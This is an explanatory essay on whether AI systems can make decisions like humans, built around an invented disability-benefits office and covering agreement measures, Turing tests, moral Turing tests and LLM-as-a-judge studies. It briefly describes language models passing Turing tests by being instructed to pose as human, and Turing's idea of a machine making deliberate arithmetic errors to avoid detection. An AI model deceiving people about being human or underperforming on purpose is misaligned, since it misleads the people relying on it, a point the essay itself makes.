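# Can AI Be Trusted to Make Decisions Like a Human?

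## What it means for a machine to decide like a human

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about particular cases, such as whether to approve a loan, admit a student or pay a benefit, or to recommend a decision to the person who makes it. Public agencies have long used programs that apply written rules. Many newer systems, called artificial intelligence (AI), derive their rules from data, and people who build or defend these systems sometimes claim that they decide like a human. People can easily conclude from this claim that such a system can take a human's place.

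Whether that step is sound depends on what "like a human" means, which an invented example can clarify. Officers at a benefits office decide disability claims. Each claim consists of a form, some medical reports and perhaps a letter in the claimant's own words. An officer reads the file, applies the scheme's criteria, and grants or refuses the claim. After a refusal, the claimant can ask for reasons and appeal. A contractor now proposes replacing the officers with a machine trained on the office's files of past decisions, arguing that the machine decides as they do.

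### Four claims in one phrase

The contractor might mean that the machine reaches the same decisions as the officers on the same claims (output likeness), that it makes the same mistakes, or that it weighs the same considerations (process likeness). Or he might mean that its decisions have the same standing as an officer's, so that someone can be asked for reasons, blamed, and required to correct a wrong decision (answerability).

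A machine can resemble a human officer in its decisions, its mistakes, what it considers or its standing, and one resemblance doesn't guarantee another. For example, a warehouse worker whose illness comes and goes might be well on the day of his medical assessment, and an officer might wrongly refuse his claim by giving that day too much weight. A machine might also refuse it, but because his letter is short and most short letters in the archive ended in refusal. It would make the same decision and the same mistake for entirely different reasons. If the machine instead considered exactly what the officer did but gave the assessment slightly less weight, it might grant the claim. Two officers at neighbouring desks could easily differ in this way. The machine could also miss every relapsing illness that the officers miss and still decide differently from them on claims where the criteria allow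 either answer. A newly hired officer has standing from her first morning, before anyone knows whether she makes the same decisions and mistakes as her colleagues or considers the same things.

Making the same decisions and making the same mistakes are the hardest to tell apart, because a machine that matched the officers on every claim would also copy all their errors. In practice agreement is lower, and the useful question is the one in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023): if a person and a model are each right on 90% of cases, are they wrong on the same 10%? For yes-or-no decisions, they would agree on 80% of cases if their mistakes never coincided, and on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) if their mistakes were independent. A contractor who advertises 82% agreement may therefore have shown only that the officers and the machine are both usually right.

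*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its largest possible value. In the example, 82% agreement scores 0, 91% scores 0.5 and full agreement scores 1. The rationale is that when both deciders are mostly right, their few errors carry most of the information about how they work.

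Models that match people in accuracy still differ from them in which cases they get wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people with neural networks at recognising objects in pictures, under 65 conditions of distortion ranging from barely noticeable to unrecognisable. On clear pictures, the models were typically more accurate than people. On moderately distorted ones, people matched one another in which pictures they got wrong more closely than the models matched people. No model came near the human ceiling overall, which is the agreement that one qualified person reaches with others on the same cases. Under moderate distortion, several models did come close on a narrower measure, which is whether a model and a person who are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

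*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) is closer to disability claims than pictures of objects are, because the task was to judge people. Human jury consultants and two machine-learning models tried to predict which way individual jurors leaned, and they agreed on most jurors. When they disagreed, both models were often right and the consultants' majority vote wrong, while the reverse was comparatively rare. A machine that makes different mistakes from people can therefore make fewer of them. Those mistakes may still be a problem for an office whose appeals staff know from experience where officers make mistakes but have no such experience with the machine.

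A machine can make the same decisions as a human without weighing the same considerations. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness and machine learning, describes a program that gives essays higher marks for sophisticated vocabulary. It may reproduce teachers' marks reasonably well, because better writers tend to use such words, but it cannot check whether an essay is coherent or true. Its marks would presumably stop matching teachers' marks as soon as students found out and began adding sophisticated words to their essays.

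The same chapter argues that high-stakes decisions about benefits, credit or admissions have rarely rested on one person's unexplained judgment. Bureaucracies make these decisions, and they require reasons and allow challenges precisely because individual officials are inscrutable and prone to bias. Defenders of automation often point out, correctly, that humans are black boxes too, but a machine that is no more opaque than an official still needs those protections and may be introduced without them.

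### Prediction, recommendation, decision and judgement

Predicting means using known information to infer something unknown. Deciding means choosing an action, and recommending means proposing one to someone who remains free to choose another. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, illustrate the difference between predicting and deciding with a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If p is the probability that the payment is fraudulent, F is the loss from approving a fraudulent payment and L is the loss from turning away an honest customer, refusing is the better choice when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × L, that is, when p is greater than L / (L + F). If F is nine times L, the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud. If F and L are equal, the threshold is 50%. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a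 20% chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second, although the prediction is the same.

The machine supplies p. The three economists use "judgement" to mean working out L and F, and their model assumes that only humans can do it. They defended this assumption in 2019 by pointing out that AI had no way to work out what people value. It would need a fresh defence now that anyone can ask an AI system to weigh L and F and get an answer. In its wider and more usual sense, judgement means weighing a particular case to reach a decision. Whether machines do that is disputed, and calling an output a "judgement" does not settle the question.

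Even the meaning of "decision" is contested. In the broad sense, a machine decision is any output of an AI system that settles a case or recommends how to settle it. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also defines the word broadly in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under the UK GDPR, the country's data protection law. Under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a system makes a decision when it evaluates or analyses personal information and reaches a conclusion that may affect what happens to someone. By contrast, a till that rejects one type of card is only applying a decision that a person made earlier.

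In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward expression of it, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) sets out. A taxpayer owed about $1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest that his accountant had asked the tax office to waive. An official keyed details into a template program and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, interest included. The taxpayer paid it, but the office later refused to waive more than a small part of the interest. All three judges thought that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt, but the majority held that nobody had decided to waive anything. Justice Kerr dissented on the ground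 that people can make decisions without explicit mental engagement, and can make ones that they did not intend.

The program in that case was a form-letter generator, not an AI system. But unless legislation provided otherwise, the majority's test would also put the legal standing of a fully automated refusal in doubt, even if its wording were identical to an officer's.

### Assistance and replacement

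Replacement means that a machine's decision takes effect without a person having decided the case. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft requires a person to review the case before the decision takes effect, with the training to understand the system's limits and the authority to change the result. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement, and neither do occasional spot checks, because they leave some cases unreviewed. By this standard, an officer who signs machine refusals without opening the files has been replaced.

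An AI can assist with a decision in many different ways. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on people making decisions with the help of language models (AI systems trained to continue text) and sorted the models' jobs into 17 roles, including second opinion, explainer and source of counterarguments. They then tested several roles on 100 radiology reports using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that its verdicts changed with the role. As a second opinion, it tended to agree with a doctor who had reported no blood clot, which made it less useful as a check on the doctor. A test of one older model on one task is weak evidence of how large the effect is, but it is enough reason for the benefits office to ask exactly what an AI "assistant" would see before it answers.

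Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform as it has before. The office could rely on the machine in this sense, as it relies on its payroll software. Trust, on a common philosophical account, is reliance on someone who can recognise that reliance, respond to it and betray it. Some authors use the word more loosely, for any well-founded reliance.

### How a machine arrives at a decision

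The older of the two usual methods is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. To prepare its input, someone turns each past claim into a row in a table, with fields such as age, diagnosis, months out of work and assessment score, and adds a label recording what the officer decided. The classifier can't use any information that has no field. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a case from a system of hand-written rules that determined who qualified for a state-provided carer. In the field for foot problems, an assessor entered "none" because the person was an amputee.

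A simple classifier gives each field a weight, adds up the weighted fields, and converts the total into a probability that an officer would grant the claim. Training adjusts the weights to make a penalty as small as possible over the whole archive. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the officer's actual decision. If the officer granted a claim to which the program gave a 90% chance, the penalty is about 0.1; if the program gave it 10%, the penalty is about 2.3. The penalty doesn't depend on why the officer granted the claim, so the program can use any pattern that lowers it, including the length of a letter. The office must still choose the probability above which it pays a claim, which brings back the bank's question about the cost of each kind of error.

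Developers can also fit a classifier to outcomes instead of past decisions, as lenders do with repayment records. Imitating past decisions can reduce the differences between officers, but it also copies the errors they share. Fitting to outcomes avoids this if the outcome is the right one, but developers often settle for whatever they can measure. Disability claims are difficult because no later event reveals who was entitled. The nearest thing to an outcome is a ruling on appeal, which is another human decision.

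Developers train a language model by cutting an enormous quantity of text into short pieces and having the model predict each piece from those before it, commonly with the same logarithmic penalty. People then compare or rate the model's answers, and further training on this feedback makes the kind of answer they preferred more probable. Many recent models are also trained on problems with checkable answers. To get a decision, the office would give the model the claim file, the criteria and an instruction, and the model would generate a verdict with reasons, piece by piece. The contractor could also train it further on the office's own files, so that it too learned to imitate the officers.

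Language models are attractive because they can give fluent reasons for a decision, while a classifier gives only a number, but those reasons need to be treated with caution. When Chappidi and colleagues had GPT-4o explain opposite verdicts on the same radiology report, both explanations used the same small defect in a lung artery, once as a sign of a clot and once as possibly too slight to count. A well-argued refusal letter is therefore weak evidence that the argument led to the refusal. This problem isn't unique to machines, since officers can also write their reasons after deciding.

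### The order of the checks

For the benefits office, the simplest check is whether people can tell the machine's decisions from an officer's. Passing shows that the wording and manner are convincing, but a wrong refusal can be convincing too. Scoring the machine on a common set of claims is more informative because it measures agreement with officers and, where there is a meaningful outcome to check against, correctness. The score doesn't show how the machine reached its decisions or whether it would do as well on different claims. To investigate that, the office has to change facts that should matter, and facts that shouldn't, and see whether the decision changes. Such tests can expose a bad reason but can't rule out others.

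Testing alone will not settle whether a decision made without understanding counts as a judgement, but philosophical argument can at least show what each answer commits someone to. Specifying the standard of intelligence resolves some disputes that are really about what the word "intelligence" means, though a machine can meet such a standard and still be unfit to decide claims. Studies of why people accept or refuse machine decisions can predict whether claimants will tolerate the new system, but people sometimes accept bad decisions and reject good ones. The question of which decisions to give to a machine comes last because it draws on all these results, and because the office must also name someone who will answer for the refusal of the warehouse worker's claim.

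## Testing whether people can tell the machine from a human

The Turing test is the best-known way to check whether people can tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he gave the woman's part to a man. In the version researchers now generally use, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

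The interrogator can ask about anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem in 15 seconds, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, giving 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing didn't remark on the error, but he explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes because perfect accuracy would give it away. A machine can therefore lose by being better than people at a task, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the test to choose a decision-maker.

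Turing wanted the game to replace the question "Can machines think?" He argued that answering that question from the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. The game put a related question in clearer terms, and typed messages kept voices and appearances out of it. Turing acknowledged the very strong objection that a machine might fail the game while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He answered that nobody need worry about this if a machine does play well. Even on his account, failing the game is weak evidence that a machine cannot think.

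Turing forecast that by about the year 2000 computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by then people would talk of machines thinking without being contradicted. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitation games, distinguishes the 70% forecast from Turing's criterion for passing, which was that the interrogator should be wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

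### Turing's replies on consciousness and originality

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the strictest reading of this argument, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. Instead of applying that standard to each other, people politely assume that everyone thinks.

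He added that teachers already play a version of the game when they use oral examinations to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learned it by rote. In his example, a machine has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the machine explains that a winter's day means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy trick if the machine could keep giving them.

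This works well against a demand for certainty, but less well against someone who merely suspects a difference. People have other grounds for crediting one another with minds, such as similar bodies and lives, which a machine lacks. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious but held that nobody had to solve the mystery to answer his question. The benefits office can adopt his idea of an oral examination. An officer who can explain why one good day doesn't settle the warehouse worker's claim, and what evidence would, has shown more than one who has written a fluent letter.

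The objection about originality came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She thought it could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect more, but that this didn't prove machines could never do more. He said machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't worked out the consequences of his own instructions. A critic might attribute the surprise to a creative act in Turing's mind, but he replied that the same would be true when a person or a book surprised him. He also described machines that would learn, and pointed out that their teachers would often have little idea what was going on inside them.

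The remark about learning has held up best. A machine might learn the rule about short letters from the benefits office's archive, though nobody would write such a rule. If Lovelace's view were true of such machines, it would be reassuring, because the office could find every rule by asking the people who wrote the rules.

### What recent tests found

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. Each participant played eight games, four of them as interrogator. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per game.

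Jones and Bergen told some of the language models only that they were taking a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background such as recent news. They gave others a persona as well, instructing them to respond as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that matches keywords and substitutes them into ready-made replies. If interrogators couldn't tell ELIZA from a human, a 50% score for a better machine might mean only that they were guessing.

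In a later round with 205 online workers, each game lasted 15 minutes and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the newer GPT-5 replaced it. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
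| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

All three models with a persona passed, in the sense that interrogators did no better than chance at telling them from a human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person in 73% of games across both groups. When the same model had only minimal instructions, they chose it in 36% of games.

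The persona changed GPT-4.5's manner but presumably not its ability to reason, so a large part of its success must have come from manner. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the pass. They argue that every program needs some kind of instructions, and that superficial tricks cannot be enough when the machine has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. The second argument is weakened by the fact that the people were not playing a part. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the people might have done as well if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

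It is also a little odd to say that interrogators couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person when it won 73% of the time, since an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 evidently differed from the people in some regular way, and interrogators mistook that difference for a sign that it was human. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that some would regularly beat others in the same test.

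*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a May 2026 experiment in Finnish that was meant to be harder for the machine. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because there is much less Finnish than English text to train on, and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They had the model write its own role instructions from the description of the experiment given to the human players, rather than designing a persona for it, and added only a rule about matching the length of the human's answers. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

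Although the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, rather than five, judges asked only about five questions each, fewer than in a typical conversation in the 15-minute games with online workers. The sample was also small, with 17 correct out of 33 decided verdicts, so the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds. The result makes it less likely that the pass is specific to American English, but it doesn't show how a machine would fare in hours of sustained questioning.

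### How judges get it wrong

People tend to credit simple programs with minds, which researchers call the ELIZA effect. *Who are you?* reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, objected when others treated it as a candidate for the Turing test. Interrogators in San Diego and online took ELIZA for the human in 23% of games, about as often as they did GPT-4o. Among the online workers, ELIZA came within three percentage points of the 30% error rate in Turing's forecast, which is a good reason not to use his forecast as a pass mark.

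When Jones and Bergen read the interrogators' explanations, they found that many had judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. These people probably based their expectations of AI on polite chatbots, and ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program, didn't behave like one. Some of the interrogators may also have been careless or gullible.

In a three-party game, a judge who picks the machine as the human also mistakes the human for a machine. Mistaking a human for a machine is called the confederate effect, after the "confederates" who play the human part in such contests. It can happen because a person knows a lot. In Jones and Bergen's games, when judges cited a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity, their verdicts were among the most accurate, but a judge who reasoned that way could easily mistake an unusually well-informed person for a machine.

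Over all 178 question rounds, the Finnish judges who relied on wording, grammar or slang were wrong much more often than right, by 35 percentage points. One of them cited a missing comma and a colloquial word form. Segersven and Henttonen found that judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and perhaps better still when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. At the benefits office, a conscientious officer who writes complete, correctly punctuated letters could easily seem less human than a machine instructed to leave out commas.

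Even when people can't tell a machine from a human, software can sometimes detect differences. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested software on 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The human interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial program that uses statistical patterns to estimate whether a machine wrote a text, was right in 89%. Against machines with a persona, human accuracy fell to 40%, while GPTZero's hardly changed. But GPTZero did little better than chance on ELIZA, which two recent language models identified every time. These detectors may have had an advantage, because the best of them came out after the models they were judging, and their developers may have trained them on similar output.

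Machines and humans can differ detectably in wording without differing in the quality of their decisions. An office that used GPTZero to reject machines would be selecting for prose that GPTZero classifies as human.

### Block's machine with every reply in store

Better judges would not remove every difficulty. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass any such test with no intelligence at all. Because the test has a time limit, only a finite number of conversations can fit into it. Imagine that programmers write out every one in which the machine's side makes sense, and store them all. At each turn the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the present one has, and sends the next line. Its answers would be as sensible as the programmers could make them, but all the good sense would be the programmers'. Block concluded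 that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers. (John Searle's better-known Chinese room is a thought experiment about understanding.)

The obvious reply is that nobody could build this machine. Suppose an interrogator never has more than 1,000 sensible things to say at any turn. In a conversation of 22 messages the interrogator sends about 11, so the store would need replies for 1,000¹¹, or 10³³, different sequences. A billion computers, each writing a billion replies a second, would take roughly 30 million years to fill it. Any real machine that passes must therefore produce its answers without storing a reply for every possible conversation. Being able to do this, even for questions that nobody foresaw, is at least part of what people mean by intelligence.

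Block knew that his machine was impractical but didn't think it mattered, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence is just the ability to give sensible answers, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be conceivable. This seems right, but passing the test can still be evidence of intelligence even if it isn't the same thing as intelligence, and it is better evidence when the questioning is longer and freer. Turing had already imagined a similar but cruder machine that played a record of someone reading a sonnet, and he thought that satisfactory, sustained answers would distinguish a machine from such a device.

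The practical reply to Block fails when nobody can ask follow-up questions. A refusal letter is a single message, so a program could write one by choosing from a few hundred stored paragraphs. Nobody could tell its letters from an officer's, because officers would have written every word. The template program in the *Pintarich* case was similar.

### Moral Turing tests

In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by their answers to moral questions. They realised that a machine could fail by giving better answers than people do, so they suggested a comparative version. In that version, the judge decides whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

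In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Undergraduates in a philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each of ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. For each act, the researchers paired a highly rated student answer with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared the pairs without being told that a machine had written any of the answers, and only seven guessed. The participants rated GPT-4's answers higher on seven of ten measures, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness. Their ratings showed no clear difference on compassion, emotion or bias.

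The researchers then told the participants that a machine had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Four in five participants were right more than half the time. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 82%, depending on the act. The participants had preferred the machine's answers but could also recognise them, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test and failed the original one. Conversely, people might be unable to pick out a machine that wrote letters as curt and vague as an overworked officer's, though no claimant would prefer those letters.

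It is less clear what participants preferred about GPT-4's answers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a peer-reviewed reply, attributes the result to style. The original data offer some support for this. GPT-4's answers were on average a quarter longer, and when participants listed the differences they had noticed, 70% included word choice and 70% included length. The test also did not involve hard decisions. Almost everyone already believes that armed robbery is wrong, so in cases like that participants were comparing explanations of a verdict they already held.

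Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) used harder cases in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes their two studies. In the first, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of other people. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes *The New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

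In that comparison, the "human experts" in the headline were one columnist. An early version of the paper claimed that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be wary of such findings because the columnist's dilemmas are so difficult. The word "perceived" in the published title is apt because raters can report how expert advice seems to them, but dilemmas of this kind have no answer key to check their ratings against.

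People can also prefer a model's advice when its verdicts differ from their own. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings rose and fell with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Such exaggerated ratings might pass for firmness in an advice column, but they could change who is paid in an office that grants every claim scoring above a threshold.

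### What the benefits office may conclude from a pass

Suppose the contractor takes 1,000 closed claims, has his machine write a decision letter for each, and shows readers each letter beside the one the officer wrote. They pick out the officer's letter 500 times. The office may conclude that readers like these can't tell the machine's letters from an officer's when they have this much time and only the letters to go on. It can probably stop worrying that claimants will find the machine's letters strange.

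The test shows almost nothing about the decisions. The machine might have refused 100 people whose claims the officers had granted, with a plausible explanation for each. Readers who had never seen the files couldn't tell which of the two letters was mistaken, so they might still identify the machine's letter in only 500 of the 1,000 pairs. A machine that agreed with the officers on all 1,000 claims but wrote stiffly might be identified much more often.

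The office could learn more by giving readers the files and letting them question both authors, as Turing's examiner questioned the poet. Experienced officers seem the natural examiners because they know which details of a claim tend to matter, but it is unknown whether they would be harder to fool. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently helped in their experiments, and they leave tests with expert interrogators to future work.

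The office also should not want the skill that wins the game. Jones described the test to UC San Diego as "a game about lying for the models", and every language model that passed in Jones and Bergen's games had instructions to convince people that it was human. If the warehouse worker writes back to ask whether a person read his letter, he needs a true answer.

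## Scoring the machine against human decisions and against outcomes

Readers who see only a decision letter can't tell whether the decision is wrong, so the benefits office has to compare the machine's decisions with either what the officers decided or what they should have decided. The first comparison is easy because the archive already holds the officers' decisions, and the contractor has good reason to prefer it because he trained his machine to imitate them. For the second, someone has to find out who was entitled to the benefit.

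### How closely the machine agrees with an officer

Suppose the machine decides 1,000 new claims, and an officer decides the same claims without seeing its answers.

| | Machine approves | Machine refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Officer refuses | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two deciders reach the same decision, here (640 + 240) / 1,000, or 88%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two deciders who each approved 70% of claims at random would both approve 49% of them (0.7 × 0.7) and both refuse 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58%.

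The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed Cohen's kappa in 1960 to measure agreement corrected for chance. It uses the same formula as error consistency, the measure of shared mistakes, but compares the decisions themselves instead of whether each was right. Here the observed agreement is 0.88 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.58, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.71.

Kappa depends heavily on how often the deciders approve claims. If the officer and the machine each approved 95% of claims, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so actual agreement of 92% would give a kappa of only 0.16. The office therefore shouldn't compare its kappa with one from a scheme that approves nearly everyone.

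An evaluator can compare the machine's agreement with the first officer to the human ceiling, which is how often two officers agree with each other. When a second officer decides the same 1,000 claims and also approves 70% of them, the two officers agree on 85%, a kappa of 0.64. The machine therefore agrees with the first officer slightly more than a colleague does.

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, since a machine can score above it. Individual officers have habits that their colleagues don't share, such as distrusting letters from family doctors or being strict about missed appointments. A machine trained on everyone's files learns mostly what the officers have in common, so it can agree with each officer more often than the officers agree with one another. The contractor could truthfully advertise this result, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that the machine is better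 than an officer.

### What the agreement figure leaves out

Before the trial, the office had marked 200 of the claims as borderline. These account for 100 of the 120 disagreements, so the officer and the machine agree on only 50% of borderline claims. They disagree on just 20 of the 800 clear claims, an agreement rate of 97.5%. The overall figure of 88% describes neither group. It would rise to about 93% in a month when only 100 claims in 1,000 were borderline, even if the machine had not improved.

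The office then pays experienced reviewers to re-examine all 1,000 claims with fresh medical evidence. They find that the officer and the machine made the same wrong decision on 60 claims. Where the two disagreed, the officer was right on 60 of the 100 borderline claims and 10 of the 20 clear ones. The officer therefore made 110 errors (60 shared, 40 borderline and 10 clear) and the machine made 130 (60 shared, 60 borderline and 10 clear).

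So the machine passed the human ceiling but made more mistakes than the officer. No one could have learned this from the agreement figures, because agreement would still have been 88% and kappa 0.71 if the machine had been right in 70 of the disagreements and the officer in 50, instead of the reverse.

If the office reviewed only the 120 disagreements to save money, it would miss the 60 shared errors, which are more than half of the officer's total. If the officer and the machine had made their mistakes independently, they would both have been wrong on only about 14 claims (0.11 × 0.13 × 1,000). Error consistency is 0.43, so they tend to fail on the same people, as one would expect of a machine trained on officers' decisions. Neither is therefore much use as a check on the other for those claims. Also reviewing a random sample of the agreed claims would be a reasonable compromise.

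The gap between 110 and 130 errors could also be due to chance. A standard calculation for paired decisions puts the 95% confidence interval for the machine's extra error rate at just below zero to just over four percentage points. Since the interval includes zero, the contractor could report "no statistically significant difference". This would be weak support for his machine, because a small enough trial will almost never find a significant difference.

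An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. The office decides in advance how large a difference it would tolerate, say three percentage points, and the machine passes only if the whole interval lies within that limit. Here the interval extends past four points, so the machine fails. The trial hasn't shown that the machine is worse than the officer either, so the office needs more claims, about four times as many to halve the width of the interval.

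### Language models in place of expert raters

Researchers have been running trials much like this one on language models that rate texts in place of experts, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The models read a document, apply written criteria and give a verdict, which is fairly close to what an officer does with a claim. They are attractive because they cost much less than experts. In a study of medical advice in Rwanda, rating one answer cost $9.17 with a clinician and about 12 cents with the most expensive model.

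*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with six Rwandan clinicians. Both groups rated answers to questions from community health workers, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as the omission of important information. The researchers decided in advance that a model would count as equivalent to the clinicians only if, with 95% probability, its odds of giving a higher rating than the clinicians were between 0.8 and 1.25, where 1 means even odds.

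No model met this standard across all the criteria combined. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a ratio of 0.88 and a plausible range from 0.71 to 1.08. Because that range includes 1, an ordinary test would have found no clear difference from the clinicians, but the range also includes values too low to count as equivalent. GPT-5 was much harsher than the clinicians, with a ratio of 0.33, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient, at 5.81. When the researchers tested each criterion separately, Claude was equivalent to the clinicians on four of the 11.

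The clinicians' low agreement with one another limited how closely a model could match them. Pairs of clinicians had an average weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of only 0.32, even though they had already discussed any difference of more than one point. Pairs of models reached 0.53, and a model paired with a clinician reached only 0.22. The models' agreement with one another could be falsely reassuring. On the criterion for demographic bias, nearly every model gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some answers and disagreed about which. An office that ran three models and paid whenever all three agreed would have no protection against a problem that all three missed.

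The clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians, much more strongly than any model favoured answers from its own model family. A model that matched the clinicians perfectly would have copied this preference. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a model might disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the correct answer, and that they couldn't test this without an independent definition of "correct".

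They also point out that their result is much bleaker than that of OpenAI's HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria. HealthBench used yes-or-no judgments of whether an answer met specific requirements, such as naming a drug and its dose. It seems plausible that models are closer to experts on such narrow questions than on a five-point scale for "logical reasoning", though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The benefits office could test this easily by asking its machine whether a report mentions relapses before asking whether the claimant is disabled.

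In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues, 2026), a panel of three models agreed with experts more closely than an individual expert agreed with the other experts. Eight experts and the three models rated 80 summaries of research papers for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. The median of the models' scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. An individual expert's correlation with the average of the other experts was 0.82.

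The result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the panel hardly distinguished between the four qualities. Its score for one quality matched the experts' ratings of a different quality almost as well, at 0.85, so it was in effect giving one overall mark four times. Similarly, if a machine gave the benefits office separate scores for a claimant's mobility and concentration, both scores might just reflect how ill the claimant seemed overall.

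The task was also easy because two of the four programs that wrote the summaries were very good and the other two were very bad, with average relevance scores of about 4.1 and 1.5 out of 5. Agreement on summaries from the same program was much lower. A median of three scores also has an advantage over a single expert's score because it smooths out individual oddities. Baumgärtel and colleagues attribute the panel's lead to this smoothing and don't claim that the models are more reliable than people.

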